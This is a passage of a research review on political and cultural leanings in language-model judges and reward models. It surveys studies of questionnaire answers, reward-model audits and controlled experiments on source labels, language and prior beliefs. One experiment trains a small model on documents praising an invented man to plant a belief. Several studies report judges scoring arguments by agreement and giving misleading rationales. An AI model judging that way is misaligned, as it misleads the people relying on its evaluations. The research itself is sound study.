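Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found the same lean in *Large Means Left*, which tested open-weight models on the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official tool for comparing party positions. They gave the models the 38 statements from the 2025 federal election version and converted each model's agreement with five parties into imaginary seats in parliament. They then averaged the seats' positions on a scale from the Left party to the far-right AfD, where a model that agreed equally with all five parties would score zero. Every model leaned left, by an average of 9% for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the largest. The apparent effect of size is based on only a handful of models, and Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Peng and colleagues that found no such effect.

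### What survives a change of format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, give consistent answers when the format of a survey question changes. It used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

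The models also assessed 600 pairs of job application letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Their judgments were unstable in this scoring task too. For letters with a long-term or short-term outlook, asking the model for its reasons before its rating had an effect of 0.770 on the paper's measure. Switching from comparing two letters to scoring each separately had an effect of only 0.053, which was not significant. A judge's leaning may therefore depend on whether the prompt asks for an explanation.

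In another test, GPT-4o compared the value of lives in 11 countries. It appeared to value some nationalities above others when the scale had no neutral option, but chose the neutral option every time there was one. Khan and colleagues treat the ranking as an artefact of the forced choice. The ranking may still matter for judging, because a judge that has to name a winner faces the same kind of forced choice.

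These results do most damage to claims about individual models. Nguyen and Ahmad reached a similar conclusion about the cultural map by computing, for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

A ratio above 1 means that noise exceeds the differences between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), and on six of GPT-4o's ten questions. A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer about homosexuality changed in 25 of 29 rewordings. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that even repeating the same prompt can change the answers of DeepSeek's models and one of Mistral's.

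A single model's coordinates are therefore poor evidence about that model, and the order of the three Qwen models is unreliable too. The small differences in human-rights violations are also doubtful, since Zhou and colleagues used one fixed prompt. The effect of size in the German study is doubtful because the small and medium-sized models differed by 5 points, while translating the statements into English moved a model's score by 3.5 points on average. The Swiss contrast is also open to doubt, because the questionnaire offered four answers and the referenda two. Barmettler argues that this could lower agreement overall but not reverse its direction.

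The evidence is stronger for the direction that the models share. The noise-to-signal ratio shows whether models can be told apart, which is hard when they all hold the same position. Random noise would scatter models to both sides of the map, but all ten landed on one side, and the two other tones moved them further that way on average. On politics, Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in results and the phrasing under 2%.

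If many models share a habit of answering, it could still look like a shared value. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that models tend to answer "no" and to choose the second option listed, and that these tendencies vary with the model and the language. Four models on the map always gave the highest possible number when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. High numbers on this question indicate tolerance, so a tendency to give high numbers would alone move a model towards self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the tone and the description of the respondent but not the direction of the scale, so their study cannot rule this out.

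### From a model's own answers to its scores

The surveys suggest that judges from different developers probably share a starting position, on the self-expression side of the map and left of centre on abstract policy questions. Replacing one developer's judge with another's may therefore leave much of a leaning in place. The surveys also suggest testing whether judges score answers that stress personal autonomy higher than equally good answers that stress duty to the family.

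These surveys do not show that a judge marks down answers it would not give. A model that calls abortion justifiable might still give full marks to a careful answer against it. A model that states no position is not necessarily a neutral judge either. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 wordings, but if it were used to score answers on those subjects, its scores might still lean either way.

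The Swiss study is a further reason for caution, because the same eight models answered two sets of political questions and their position on one did not predict their position on the other. Scoring another model's answer is even less like answering either set than the two sets are like each other.

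## Audits of whose opinions reward models score highest

A reward model only scores text, so auditing one avoids the problem that the views a model states can differ from those it scores highly. The researcher gives the model competing opinions and compares their scores. Refusals, which caused missing answers in the questionnaire studies, cannot occur. Researchers have run such audits with the answer options of opinion polls and with every word in a model's vocabulary.

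### Scoring every option in an opinion poll

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) audited seven open reward models with polls. For each option in a poll question, the reward model receives the question, the full list of options and that option as the answer, and returns a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into percentages by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. These percentages can then be compared with the answers of any group of people.

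When the options have an order, such as "very good" to "very bad", Elle uses the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one set of percentages into the other. With N options:

alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1), averaged over all questions

Alignment is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for two groups at opposite ends of every scale. For example, a reward model might score four options 2, 1, 0 and 0, which the softmax turns into about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. If 40% of a group chose the first option, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, the alignment is 0.88.

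Elle's main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans, with answers from 60 demographic groups. A second source, PRISM, records people's conversations with chatbots along with their age, religion, region and other traits. Elle used a different distance measure for PRISM because its answers have no natural order.

Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, it ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for one built on Pythia, a family of open models. But the seven models' rankings of the OpinionQA groups were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and party groups (0.83), and least similar for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). Alignment was highest for Southerners with less formal education, people with family incomes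 below $30,000, and people who named a party other than the main ones. It was lowest for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

This education result is the opposite of what Occhipinti and colleagues found for chat models, whose ratings best matched those of college-educated annotators. The studies measured different things, and a weakness in the poll method may explain part of the conflict.

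The softmax is sensitive to the size of the scores. If the reward model in the example gave scores of 4, 2, 0 and 0, it would rank the options in the same order, but its alignment with the same group would fall from 0.88 to 0.73. Some of the difference between Beaver and the Pythia model could therefore come from the scales of their scores. Elle puts more weight on the order of the groups, because training depends on which answer scores higher, not on the scores themselves.

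The ranking of the groups has a similar problem, though. A reward model that scores all the options about equally will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. If it gives four options equal scores, its alignment is 1 with a group split evenly among them, and 0.70 with a group in which 70% choose the first option and 10% choose each of the others. People at either political extreme probably agree among themselves more than people who answer "other" when asked for their party. The ranking could therefore reflect how divided each group is as well as what its members believe.

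Elle also scored one survey question across 265 combinations of model, prompt and format, and found no significant change in how the options ranked. Khan and colleagues found more instability in chat models, but Elle's result covers only one question.

### Stereotypes, and prompts that name a group

Polls have no right answers, so Elle also used two tests of stereotyping whose answer options are labeled. In one example from the first test, BBQ, witnesses see a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. One version gives no further information, so the right answer is "unknown". In another version the Christian man confesses, so he is the right answer.

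Three of the models (Ultra, Starling and LLMBlender) did well on BBQ. Beaver and DeBERTa tended to choose the stereotyped answer, while the two Pythia models tended to choose "unknown". Beaver never chose "unknown". When Elle removed that option, Beaver chose the right person in 45% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance, so much of its apparent prejudice may be poor comprehension.

The second test, StereoSet, offers three continuations of a sentence. For "He is an Arab from the Middle East", one describes him as a pacifist, one describes him as a probable terrorist, and one is about a dog that wants a walk. Beaver, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia model showed little preference among the three kinds, even though one is irrelevant. Ultra, which had done well on BBQ, consistently preferred the stereotype. Evidently, a reward model that uses evidence well can still reward a prejudice when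 it has no evidence to use. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title from tests of 27 models, whose scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, range from 47.8 to 95.0.

Elle tested whether telling a reward model whose views to reflect makes it match that group better. The prompts were a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a question about the trait followed by its answer. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised measure), and most models matched the target group better with no such prompt. On StereoSet, the prompts made Beaver and LLMBlender more likely to reward stereotypes and DeBERTa less likely. These results are perhaps unsurprising, since the models take no instructions.

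Elle's seven models date from 2023, and Elle gathered most of the data in 2024. The models are small by current standards, so the particular groups whose opinions they match are a poor guide to which groups today's reward models match.

### American preferences without American raters

In an earlier audit, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) collected 554 questions from Reddit that could be answered with a country's name, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, they had the Starling reward model score 181 answers, each naming a different country. They then ranked the countries on each question, reversed the ranking for unflattering questions, and averaged each country's ranks.

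In Starling's ranking, the United States finished above 99.4% of the other countries, with only Morocco ahead of it. Among the roughly 20 countries that the polling firm Gallup asks Americans about, the ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American opinion in 2017 and 0.85 with opinion in 2023. Starling matched American opinion this closely even though its preference data came from GPT-4, which ranked the answers in place of human raters.

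Ryan and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were built from, using 245 questions from international surveys that people in seven countries had answered.

| The model's agreement with the United States minus its agreement with the other country | Llama 2, before alignment | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | +0.3 points | +4.5 points |
| China | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
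| Nigeria | −2.5 points | +3.5 points |

The other chat models moved the same way. The shifts are modest, and the gap between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly. Meta did not release the intermediate model, so it is unclear whether Llama 2 Chat's shifts came from the example answers used in its training or from the preference training that followed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found a comparable pattern in the Chinese chat model DeepSeek-R1, whose answers agreed about equally with those of the six top-ranked countries, as if averaging their views.

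The chat model trained with the Starling reward model ranked countries much as its base model, Mistral 7B, did, and did not adopt the reward model's ranking. Ryan and colleagues infer that a reward model has little influence on subjects that do not come up in training. But if a researcher uses the reward model as a judge to compare two answers about where to go on holiday, its opinion of the countries directly affects the scores.

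### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

An audit based on poll questions covers only the opinions that a pollster thought of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided that limit in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by scoring every possible one-token reply to a question. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and there are about 128,000 in Llama 3's vocabulary and 256,000 in Gemma's. They asked ten reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used the scores to rank every token in each model's vocabulary from best reply to worst.

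One small reward model ranked "blacks" among the worst replies, next to "killers" and "massacres". Longer replies also scored lower when they mentioned homosexuals, Black people or Jews. Christian and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to be harmless. If raters reject answers that abuse a group, a reward model may learn to penalise the group's name. A judge model that does this could give an answer about discrimination a lower score because it names the group affected.

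The highest-scoring tokens differed by base model. One developer trained a Gemma reward model and a Llama reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom". Across all ten models, base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently two models ranked the tokens.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether that contrast was part of a broader pattern. They used a dictionary, built and validated by psychologists, of words related to agency (a person's own goals, such as success, skill and freedom) and communion (relationships, such as love, family and friendship). They gave the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the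 worst.

When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing, so Llama-based models don't simply give high scores to words like "freedom" wherever they appear.

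On average, both Gemma-based and Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

A second dictionary covered five moral themes. On the positive questions, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the preference for care reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the models ranked the words the same way whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, so those results may reflect a preference for the words more than for the values.

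### Where the difference begins

Most of the Gemma-based models in that comparison had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have caused the contrast. Christian and colleagues therefore tested two of the language models from which developers build reward models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are close in size. They measured the probability each gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The same split appeared in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the original pretrained versions, which had not been trained on preference ratings.

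They also asked what reward would turn one model into the other. In the mathematics of preference training, a reward raises an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. One can run this backwards, because the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a word acts as a hidden reward for that word. In practice, the plain ratio gives the largest values to junk that neither model would ever say, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by how likely the word is:

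score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. A word with a probability of 10% in Gemma and 60% in Llama scores 0.63. A fragment whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a much larger ratio but scores almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure recovered all ten.

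They then applied it to the original question about the greatest thing ever. Of 85,517 tokens shared by the two vocabularies, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. Using a larger model therefore does not obviously avoid this pattern, although this part of the evidence comes from one question.

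### How much preference data it takes to shrink the gap

In one experiment, training on preference data reduced the gap between two reward models' inherited values but did not close it. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with the same data and settings, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. When they used about 77,000 pairs of answers from the developer Skywork, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In that time, the Gemma version raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama version moved the other way, raising its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowering them for "accuracy".

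They repeated the training on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection. The amount of data affected the results, but its source made little difference.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap between agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much smaller |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remains |
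| Llama and Gemma, as trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Remains |

Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did. With Skywork's data, its gap did not shrink and may have widened. The last row calls for caution because that team's training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, and may also preserve its values. The retrained models were also small, and Christian and colleagues trained only a limited set of added parameters, leaving the original ones unchanged. Full retraining might remove more of what the models inherited.

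The figure of 100,000 pairs is therefore a rough estimate from two base models and two kinds of value. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to build a judge that represents, say, women or conservatives, because each group would have to supply about that many comparisons before its ratings outweighed the base model's influence. For some base models, even that many would not be enough.

Two judges trained on the same people's preferences can thus differ in their values. The judge's leaning, λ in the earlier formula, comes partly from its raters and partly from its base model, so it can't be inferred from the raters alone. If a researcher trains one judge on women's ratings using Gemma and another on men's ratings using Llama, their disagreements could come from the base models rather than the raters' gender. Using the same base model for both would fix that comparison, but both judges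 would still inherit that model's leaning. The models being compared also inherit values from their base models, though this does less harm when they start as copies of one model.

Agency and communion are also close to the value contested in the example of the woman whose parents oppose her marriage. A Llama-based judge might favour the answer that left the decision to her, and a Gemma-based judge the one that sought her parents' blessing. The audits cannot confirm this, because they scored single words and an answer to that woman would run to several paragraphs. Christian and colleagues see early evidence that the results extend to longer text in their 2025 study, where a search for high-scoring replies of several tokens gave the same broad pattern.

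### Left-leaning scores from training on facts

The origin of a reward model's leaning is most disputed when the leaning is political. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data, including the Ultra model that Elle later audited, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

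Ordinary preference data reflects opinions, so the researchers next trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used Pythia models of three sizes and four sets of facts, covering science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They searched the sets for political content, found it in about 2% of one and under 1% of the others, and removed it. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

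One reading is that the lean is a bias, because training on facts has nothing to do with politics. Another is that the reward models learned to recognise truth, and the left-leaning statements contained more of it. Fulay and colleagues cite research relevant to this second reading, on partisan differences in trust in science and susceptibility to misinformation. On this reading, a higher score for a left-leaning statement about climate change measures accuracy, so in the earlier formula it belongs to q rather than to the judge's leaning.

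The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that accuracy drives the scores. If it did, the lean should be strongest where the parties disagree about facts. In the models trained on truthfulness data, the lean on climate change did not differ significantly from the general pattern. These models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, a dispute largely about interests and values, and they favoured the right-leaning statements on the death penalty and taxation. Many of the pairs also contain statements that are neither true nor false, such as those about whether marriage should be only between a man and a woman.

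In the three reward models trained on ordinary preferences, climate change had one of the two strongest leftward effects of any topic. These models may lean left partly because they score accurate statements higher, but ratings from people who care about the climate would produce the same result.

Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model could confuse the two. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but its results had no clear relationship to the lean for the other three sets. Subtler differences in wording could still matter, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of every pair and may write one side more persuasively.

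The lean may instead come from the base model. Fulay and colleagues left open where it originates, and Christian and colleagues present their finding as an answer. But they measured agency, communion and moral themes, not party politics. The evidence on the politics of base models conflicts. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that most policy recommendations from base models already lean left, though less strongly than those from chat models. Its classifications came from GPT-4o mini, which may have its own leaning. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues in which base models tended to lean right and moved left with later training.

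Training the same Pythia models on the same facts, but with the labels "true" and "false" assigned at random, could separate these explanations. If the lean remained, the difference between true and false statements would not be its cause. If the lean disappeared, something in that difference would be producing it, and researchers would then have to check each pair of political statements to see whether the higher-scoring one was more accurate.

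## Controlled experiments that change only the values, language or source of a text

The political statements that Fulay and colleagues scored differed in more than their politics, so a higher score for one side could have several causes. A controlled experiment rules out most of these causes by changing only one feature of a text. Such experiments are the most direct test of a leaning in scoring, but they work only if the change does not affect the text's quality and the judge answers the question the researchers meant to ask. Several of the experiments fall short on one of these conditions.

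### How judges place a political answer

A judge can reward a political value only if it detects that value in an answer. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested this while building a measure of the values that models express. It put eight language models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as forming a union or teaching gender theory in elementary schools. Judges graded each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The study counts five of these as left-wing, including egalitarianism, and five as right-wing, including deference to authority. It centred each grade on zero, multiplied it by a weight for that trait and added up the results to give a total between −100 (entirely right-wing) and +100 (entirely left-wing).

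The judges were Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the researchers' own early results, Grok 4.1 was the furthest right of the models, GPT-4.1 mini was the furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the middle. As a check, the judges scored three control answers. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1, the balanced one 15.5 and the right-leaning one −62.3.

The judges could evidently tell the three apart. Khetan and Khetan also say that the judges "strongly penalize" right-leaning answers, but the scale measures how right-wing an answer is, not its quality, so the right-leaning control may have been more extreme than the left-leaning one.

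The figure of 15.5 is harder to interpret. If the judges treated their own left-of-centre views as neutral, they should have placed a balanced answer to the right of zero, but they placed it to the left. They may associate any fair-minded answer with left-wing traits, or the figure may come from how the researchers classify balance. One of the researchers' left-wing traits is "nuanced pragmatism", which they define as a tendency to balance competing values, and one of their right-wing traits is "moral certainty". Under the published weights (0.875 and −1), a balanced answer that got 18 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else would score 13, with 7 points from pragmatism and 6 from certainty, even if the judge saw nothing left-wing in it except its balance.

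The judges differed least on the balanced answer, with a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 7.8 for the left-leaning answer and 10.6 for the right-leaning one. This is consistent with the weights having produced the balanced answer's score, because judges from opposite ends of the range would then agree on it. A leaning shared by all three judges would also produce that agreement. Either way, zero is not the neutral point on this scale. Seven of the eight models tested scored between 25 and 39, or between 9 and 23 when measured from the balanced answer. That correction depends on a single control text.

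### One word in a claim

Recognising a political position is harmful only if the judge then gives higher scores to positions it agrees with when agreement should not count. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested for this by having 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. The simplest test compared a one-sentence claim with its negation. The claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1, and the claim that it cannot scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither contains an argument.

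The researchers measure belief indirectly. For harmful stereotypes and misinformation, they assume that a model learned the negated claim in training. On the harmful claims, published gaps in favour of the negated version range from 0.78 points for Qwen3 4B to 2.56 for Aya Expanse 8B, with GPT-4o mini at 1.57. The largest gap overall was 3.4 points, for Tülu 3 on misinformation.

The full dataset has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, including developed arguments for opposing positions. A bare assertion that matched a judge's training could score 6 or 7 while a well-made argument against that assertion scored 1 or 2. Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and instructions to set agreement aside widened it in 35–43% of conditions.

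The 88% figure in the study's abstract describes the reasons judges gave for unsupported high scores, not the share of ratings that were biased. The researchers examined cases in which a judge gave 5 or more to a one-line claim with no evidence. In 88% of these cases, the judge's explanation noted the missing evidence despite the high score. In 11% it referred vaguely to experts or scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited particular studies or institutions that the claim had not mentioned.

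The judges may reasonably have found some claims, such as that vaccines do not cause autism, more convincing because they are true. To rule out this explanation, the researchers invented a man, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents praising him. Afterwards, scores for some one-line claims, such as that he is honest, rose from 1 to 6, and scores for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect.

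The average shifts were much smaller than in these examples, between 1.0 and 1.7 points. Scores for the examples were also erratic, with some one-line praise of Anvik scoring 1 before training and some scoring 7. The critical version was trained on its documents up to 500 times, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary models. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because there were no facts about Anvik for the judge to follow.

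Preference training seems to widen the gap. Zahraei and colleagues compared Tülu 3 at successive stages of training. On misinformation, the gap was 2.44 points after training on example answers, 3.29 after DPO and 3.14 after a final round of reinforcement learning. They attribute the increase to the preference data rather than the DPO method, but comparing stages of one model cannot separate the two.

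They then ran three other tasks on 200 of the harmful and false claims. In the first, judges graded well-written essays that had the same structure but reached different conclusions. In the second, judges scored two debaters whose speeches had the same structure, one of whom defended the true side. In the third, judges checked a claim against a document. The document supported the claim, but the claim contradicted what the model had learned in training.

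| Judge | Change in essay score for a harmful conclusion | Debate advantage of the true side, harmful claims | Rate of overriding the document, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.40 | +2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.76 | +2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.76 | +0.36 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | +0.62 | 89% |

A judge's result on one task poorly predicts its result on another. Llama 3.1 8B hardly marked down the essays but overrode the document almost as often as Gemma did. Ignoring a document that supports misinformation may also be good judgment, so the last column is weaker evidence of a fault. Prompting for explicit reasoning widened the gap in 40% of conditions, and in the debates it raised OLMo's gap from 0.36 to 2.86.

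All of these gaps except Anvik's come from claims with a false or abusive side, whereas neither answer to the woman whose parents oppose her marriage is false. A second dataset, of 2,947 pairs that differ only in the group they name, comes closer to contested values. GPT-4o mini refused to say whether atheists or Jews are more moral, but when it rated how persuasive one-line claims were, it gave "Atheists are moral" a 5, the same claim about Muslims a 3 and the one about Jews a 2. Gemma 2 9B gave a 7 to the claim that Black people should be allowed to own property and a 1 to the same claim about white people, which it said "perpetuates racism". Gemma may have been reacting more to the kind of person who would write such a sentence than to the claim itself.

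One result seems to conflict with these findings. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a language-model judge rated arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported when they contradicted the beliefs of the models that made them. If the judge shared those beliefs, it gave higher scores to positions it disagreed with. But the researchers measured the debaters' beliefs, not the judge's. They also did not hold the quality of the arguments constant, since a model may write differently when it argues against its own view.

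### The same text under another nationality

Researchers can test whether a judge reacts to a text's stated author by changing the author and keeping the text the same. Germani and Spitale ran such a test in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025). OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in all. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement as a percentage under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the statement had no stated author. In the others, it was attributed to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models. The results below come from the May 2025 preprint.

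When the statements were shown without an author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater, and usually near 95%. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models are not ideologically polarised. The figures do not show that the models are neutral, because the same four models wrote and rated the statements. If the models shared a leaning, they would write similar statements and agree just as strongly. On healthcare, for example, all four supported universal access.

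Taiwan was the main exception. With no author named, DeepSeek's agreement averaged 92% with its own statements on the island's sovereignty but 56% with Grok's, so the gap came from the text itself.

Adding the words "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four judges. The fall was largest for DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, at 6.2 points over all topics and 24.4 points on international relations. International relations made up an eighth of the statements, so it accounts for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall. On the same topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2, 2.6 for o3-mini and 4.5 for Mistral, though Mistral's fall was not significant. Attributing a statement to an unnamed language model moved each judge's average by less than one point.

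On some topics, the label had no effect or the opposite effect. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the author was labelled Chinese (by 1.2 points) and slightly less when the author was labelled American (by 1.5). On healthcare, the American label lowered agreement instead, most of all for Grok 2. On the environment, the Chinese label made no visible difference.

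The judges' explanations suggest a reason. DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to hold that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2 gave a case for universal public healthcare 95%, but 0% when the author was described as American, explaining that the proposal did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale argue that the judge rates the text against the view it expects someone from the author's country to hold, usually the government's. On this account, the judge marks down authors from any country who depart from that view, not Chinese authors in particular.

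The University of Zurich's news article about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports that DeepSeek's agreement on topics like Taiwan fell by "up to 75 percent". That figure probably describes the statements with the largest falls, because the preprint's figures imply an average fall of about 51 points on Taiwan if the three topics in international relations count equally.

The study's main weakness for this report is that Germani and Spitale measured agreement and did not ask about the quality of the answers. A judge can disagree with an answer and still rate it as clear, helpful and well argued. The label effect also depends on the judge being told the source. A judge told that one model learned from Chinese raters might assess that model's answers by how well they match what a Chinese person would be expected to say. Hiding whose ratings trained each model removes this cue,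 unless the answers themselves reveal it.

### Judges compared with two groups of raters

The experiments above compare a judge's scores with each other. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, compared judges' scores with the ratings of people from two cultures, using images instead of text. They generated 626 pictures of food, fashion and architecture, half with American subjects and half with Chinese ones. The pictures came in pairs, such as an American and a Chinese celebratory meal, and both pictures in a pair had the same question, which called for a judgment on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than a fact. Such judgments can differ by culture, as with convenience-store food, which many Americans associate with low quality and many people in China associate with a fresh, reliable meal.

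Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated every picture. Ratings were consistent within each group (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese). The two groups' ratings were slightly negatively correlated (−0.12) and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups agreed on which culture each picture showed, so they disagreed about the pictures' merits.

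Six judges rated the same pictures. Three came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The table gives the average distance, in points, between the judges' ratings and those of each group.

| | Distance from American raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American pictures | 0.87 | 1.10 |
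| Chinese pictures | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All pictures | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Overall, the judges were closer to the Chinese raters, which is unexpected given the cultural surveys. The difference was mostly in Chinese food and fashion, while architecture was nearly neutral.

Much of the apparent lean toward the Chinese raters comes from the judges seldom giving low ratings. Between 6% and 16% of their ratings were 1s or 2s, depending on the judge. On the 213 pictures that the American raters put at 2 or below, the judges went that low only 10–24% of the time. Suppose American raters give a picture a 2, Chinese raters give it a 4, and a judge gives almost everything 3.5. The judge is 1.5 points from the Americans and 0.5 from the Chinese, so it appears to side with the Chinese raters without having any preference between the cultures. The Chinese raters were usually the more generous group on the disputed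 pictures in this set, and Lee and colleagues accept that the direction of the result depends on this.

The judges' raw scores support that reading. American raters scored the American pictures 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese raters scored the American pictures 0.85 points lower. The judges scored the American pictures 0.16 points higher. Their scores therefore depend little on the values in the pictures, but they match American raters' scores badly on Chinese pictures.

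Lee and colleagues argue that a leaning remains even after accounting for the judges' reluctance to give low ratings. When they told the judges to answer as an American, five of the six still rated Chinese pictures more like the Chinese raters did. But the instruction removed only part of the reluctance. On pictures that the American raters scored at 2 or below, the judges gave ratings that low in only 22–27% of cases, even with the most effective American instruction. The remaining reluctance could therefore explain the remaining leaning.

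Showing the judges five rated examples, one for each point on the scale, did not help either. On Chinese pictures, the share of 1s and 2s stayed at 11–13%, and the share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. Which group had supplied the example ratings made little difference.

Where a judge was developed made little difference in this test. On Chinese pictures, the American judges were on average 1.00 points from the Chinese raters and 1.74 from the American raters, while the Chinese judges were 0.88 and 1.92 points away. Both groups of judges were closer to the Chinese raters, the Chinese judges slightly more so. Across all pictures, the effect of origin was about 0.1 points, and it disappeared when the researchers used correlations instead of distances.

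With only ten annotators, each group's average depends heavily on individuals. The annotators were familiar with both cultures, which probably made the groups more alike than two random samples would be. The pictures are also artificial, although a repeat with 30 pairs of real photographs found the same pattern, but weaker.

### The same answer in another language

Language is the easiest of these features to change without changing the content, because a good translation preserves the meaning. Two studies from 2026 changed only the language and found that judges favour opposite sides depending on how they judge.

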